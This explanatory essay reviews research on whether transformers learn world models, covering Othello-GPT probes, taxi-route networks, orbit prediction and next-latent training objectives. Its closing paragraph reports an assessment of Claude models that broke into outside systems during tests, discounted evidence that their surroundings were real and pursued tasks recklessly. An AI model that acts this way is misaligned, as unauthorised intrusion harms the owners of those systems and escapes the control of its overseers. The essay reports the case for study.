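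*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the network's representation of the board was simpler than it had seemed. A linear probe classifies only about 75% of squares correctly when trained to distinguish black from white, but 99.6% when trained to distinguish "mine" from "yours", labels that swap after every move. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the work with seven kinds of language model, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and reports more direct evidence that they learn the layout of the board.

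The board doesn't explain everything Othello-GPT does, however. In the second half of a game, the network often computed the legal moves before the layer where a probe could read the whole board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it also has simpler methods that don't need the full board.

### The "bag of heuristics"

A 2024 interim report, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, examined how the network works out the board and found many separate rules, each covering a small area. One rule is roughly "if someone plays A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 are probably the opponent's". It gives the wrong answer when B4 or C4 belongs to the current player, but later layers usually correct it. Individual neurons in three of the eight layers almost perfectly detected 75% of the 1,036 disc patterns that can make a move legal. The report tentatively concluded that the network has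 no compact algorithm, but did not rule one out.

Readers of the report replied that this might be the only practical way for such a network to work out the board. Doing so one move at a time can take 60 steps, and Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so it has to do many partial checks in parallel. An ordinary program for finding legal moves would also look like a long series of local checks to someone who could see only the processor.

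A set of local rules can also be robust. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues replaced moves chosen by Othello networks with other moves. The network trained on random games still made almost no illegal moves, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately. This may be because championship players avoid bad positions, so their games cover fewer kinds of board, but this network also had less than a hundredth as much training data.

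It's less clear that the network can reuse its internal model of the board for new purposes. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* tested this by giving every board a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tuning a network on 100 labelled games, and checking whether it gave the same label to different games that led to the same board. A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 out of 1, and an untrained one scored 0.71. Networks often seemed to treat two boards as the same if both allowed the same next moves.

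But the paper's other results are more favourable to the network. The Othello-trained transformer correctly judged which player had more discs 96% of the time, and the untrained one 75%. It had clearly learned something reusable about the board in training, even if 100 random labels weren't enough to show it.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues also trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of moves such as "north, north, east". The real map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way connections between them. One transformer learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and one from random walks.

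All three did very well by ordinary standards. Between 96% and 99% of their routes were valid, and the network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time. Nearly all their next moves were legal.

Predicting legal next moves is weak evidence that a language model has a good world model. Suppose two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will make a legal move more than 99% of the time, because columns are rarely full.

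Vafa and colleagues therefore tested longer continuations. If two routes end at the same corner and have the same destination, any directions that are valid after one are valid after the other. A network that accepts a continuation after only one of them makes a compression error. They also tested the opposite, whether the network could tell different places apart, and forced it to make detours by replacing some of its moves with random legal ones:

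| Training routes | Compression score (1 is perfect) | No detours | 1% of moves replaced | 10% replaced | 75% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered distances | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The last four columns show the share of routes that were valid. The shortest routes in training averaged about 40 moves, so if each move has a 1% chance of being replaced, roughly a third of trips will include a replacement. The network's success fell by almost a third, which suggests that a single unexpected turn usually made it fail.

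Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by each network's routes. Even the map from the random-walk network contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, those routes produced a map much closer to the real one, so random slips alone didn't explain the network's map.

The Quanta Magazine article *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* cites this experiment as evidence that generative AI learns bags of heuristics instead of world models. The article describes the detours as a random closure of 1% of the streets, but the experiment replaced 1% of the moves. The collapse happened only in the networks trained on shortest routes; the network trained on random walks did as well with 1% of its moves replaced as with none.

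### A good map and a lost driver

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside these same networks and reached a different conclusion about the random-walk one. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, they found that it contains an accurate map. They could identify 99.6% of intersections from the network's internal activity with at least 90% accuracy. When they edited the activity to put the taxi at a different corner next to its destination, the network usually chose the correct move from the new corner.

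The network's main problem was losing track of its location on the map, rather than errors in the map itself. It stores thousands of intersections in a small space, so their codes overlap. On long routes, the code for the current intersection can weaken and be overridden by the code for another. The network then outputs a move that is legal at that other intersection instead of the current one.

Overlapping codes are less harmful than might be expected, because the network tends to give similar codes to intersections with the same legal moves. If it confuses two such intersections, its next move is usually still legal, and its record of recent positions can help it recover. Grouping by legal moves, which looked like a flaw in the Othello study, may therefore make this network more robust.

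The test also created situations that were rare in training. The random walks typically started 9 moves from their destination, while the test routes started 32 moves away. Cases where the taxi had already made 60 moves but was still at least 20 from its destination made up 0.1% of training and 5.4% of the test. So even with a good map, the model failed in some cases because it had seen few like them in training.

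To check the diagnosis, Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the code for the correct intersection after every move. The share of routes without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. In a harder test that kept forcing the taxi to make the moves the network ranked lowest, success rose only from 63.1% to 71.9%. Strengthening the code removed about a quarter of the failures in that test, so there must be another cause as well.

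Their comparison of networks shows where the map itself was at fault:

| Network | Intersections identified reliably | Connections recovered | Success with forced detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 12.7% | 23.5% | 0.0% |
| Shortest, altered distances | 17.1% | 12.2% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 89.2% | 63.1% |
| Random walks, smaller network | 99.7% | 81.9% | 77.5% |

The networks trained on shortest routes have poor maps and can't handle detours, so the original explanation holds for them but not for the random-walk network. The smaller network recovered slightly fewer connections than the large one but handled detours better, because it lost track of its position less often.

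Compared with random walks, shortest routes have a weakness similar to that of expert robot demonstrations, because a driver who always takes the best route provides no examples of recovering from a wrong turn. The random-walk data was also about three times the size of the larger shortest-route set, so variety may not account for the whole difference in results.

### Changing what the network learns to predict

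If ordinary training gives a network too little reason to track its position, a different training objective might help. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, add a small network that predicts the transformer's next latent state:

*h′* = *f*(*h*, next word)

For the taxi, the "word" is the next move, so *f* is a standard world model with moves as actions. Training penalises errors in both the next word and the next latent state. The transformer therefore has to summarise everything relevant so far in *h*, whereas an ordinary transformer can keep looking back at earlier words. As with the Just Action Models, the extra predictor isn't needed after training.

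Teoh and colleagues tested this on the random walks, again with 75% of moves replaced:

| Training objective | Valid routes with detours | Compression score |
|---|---|---|
| Next move | 85% | 0.65 |
| Next eight moves | 95% | 0.64 |
| Next move and latent state | 95% | 0.71 |

The latent objective gave the most consistent map, but predicting several moves ahead worked just as well for detours. Even the ordinary network did better than Vafa and colleagues' version, which scored 74%. Teoh and colleagues trained for six passes through the data instead of one, which may explain the difference.

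Beckmann and colleagues also tried the latent objective, on their smaller network. The share of connections they could recover rose from 81.9% to 94.8%, but success with forced detours rose only from 77.5% to 78.5%. Robustness probably improved so little because the map wasn't the main weakness.

The objective helped more with an arithmetic puzzle in which the network must combine given numbers to reach a target. On targets absent from training, accuracy rose from 33% to 59%, though another method, predicting several words ahead, reached 57%. For general language models with 1.3 billion parameters, average accuracy on standard tests rose only from 58.8% to 59.2%. It's therefore unclear how much the objective would help a large modern model.

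### Orbits without gravity

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* applies the behavioural approach to physics. The researchers trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, with an *R*² above 0.9999 (1 is perfect). They then fine-tuned it to output the gravitational force on a planet, which should follow Newton's law:

*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

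Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and *r* is the distance between them. Given 1% of the true forces in our solar system, the transformer predicted the rest badly.

The researchers next fine-tuned the model on thousands of simulated systems and searched for the formula that best fitted its answers. They found a different formula for each of five samples, including one in which the force depended on cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) and not on distance. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities found Newton's law every time, so the test was possible to pass.

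The force on a planet depends partly on the planet's own mass, which can barely be inferred from its orbit, so the researchers included two true forces from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. Within an orbit, only the distance changes, so the transformer just had to learn how the force varies with distance.

In their reply, Liu and colleagues blame the way the transformer received its data. The original researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin a random code, so the transformer had to learn which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues found that a linear readout of the trained network's codes recovered the coordinates with an *R*² of only about 0.86, so the network couldn't measure distances accurately enough to work out the forces that depend on them.

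Liu and colleagues got a transformer to represent the force by changing its inputs and training. But they read the force from inside the network and didn't repeat the fine-tuning test, so it isn't certain that their transformer could apply the law to a new task.

### From small networks to language models

All these networks are tiny by current standards, and each was trained on only one world. There are few direct tests of general language models. Vafa and colleagues gave models seating puzzles with three people and three chairs. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But when two sets of clues meant the same thing, it often accepted different further clues after each, so its compression score was 0.21. The orbit researchers asked o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to fill in missing forces from ten examples per orbit, without telling them that the numbers were forces. Most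 answers were poor. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so these results are weak evidence about today's models.

There is also evidence that networks can learn to look ahead. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that the network in the chess program Leela Chess Zero represents the best future moves, and that in some positions its choice of move depends on these representations. The network is a transformer, though not a language model, and it does this without an external search. So a network that outputs moves directly can learn more than rules of thumb.

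### Giving an agent an explicit model

An engineer can also give a language-model agent a world model to consult before acting. The 2026 survey *World Models* describes WebDreamer, in which a language model predicts in words what each possible click on a web page would do, and the agent uses these predictions to choose a click. WebDreamer did substantially better on web tasks than agents that only reacted to the current page.

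The predictions come from a language model, so the agent gains no new source of knowledge about websites. It may benefit from using what a language model already knows, or from the extra computation. The survey also reports that the predictions become much less accurate over longer sequences, as do the rollouts of other world models.

The largest reported gain in unfamiliar environments comes from Schema, which writes each game's rules as a program. Schema also keeps a record of past moves, which may account for some of that gain.

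A faulty rule is easier to find in a program than in a network's weights. Beckmann and colleagues had to study a network's internals in detail to find out why a taxi took a wrong turn. A language model can also write such a program when it needs one, so lacking a built-in explicit model does not limit it permanently.

### What remains of the claim that they are limited

Language models can now manage long and original tasks, although LeCun's view that they lack foresight is sometimes taken to mean that they can't. Language-model agents often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s, as Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. In December, an Anthropic model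 settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces, by building a counterexample, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* by Matemáticas y sus fronteras.

Nobody could have reached these results by repeating known answers. The extraction theorems suggest that agents that succeed at many long tasks must have substantial predictive knowledge, whether or not engineers gave them a separate component for it.

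But an agent needs an accurate world model less in mathematics and software than in most other settings. The rules of a proof don't change halfway through, and a proof checker rejects every invalid step. A programmer can run the code, read the error message and undo the change. In these settings, an agent can often try an action instead of predicting its effect. A robot carrying a glass or an agent about to send a payment can't rely on trial and error, because its mistakes may be impossible to undo.

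This leaves a narrower claim, that language models can be unreliable when they must predict the effects of an action before taking it, in conditions their training barely covered. The taxi networks show that good results in ordinary conditions may not reveal this weakness. They also show that a good internal map doesn't guarantee good behaviour, so some of the remaining failures may have little to do with the quality of the world model.

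Current results in unfamiliar settings fit this narrower claim. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6.2 Astra learned the rules of new games, but less reliably when it could keep only its notes and had to reconstruct what it had already worked out.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It also judged that they had pursued their tasks recklessly, so a more accurate picture of their situation might not have stopped them.
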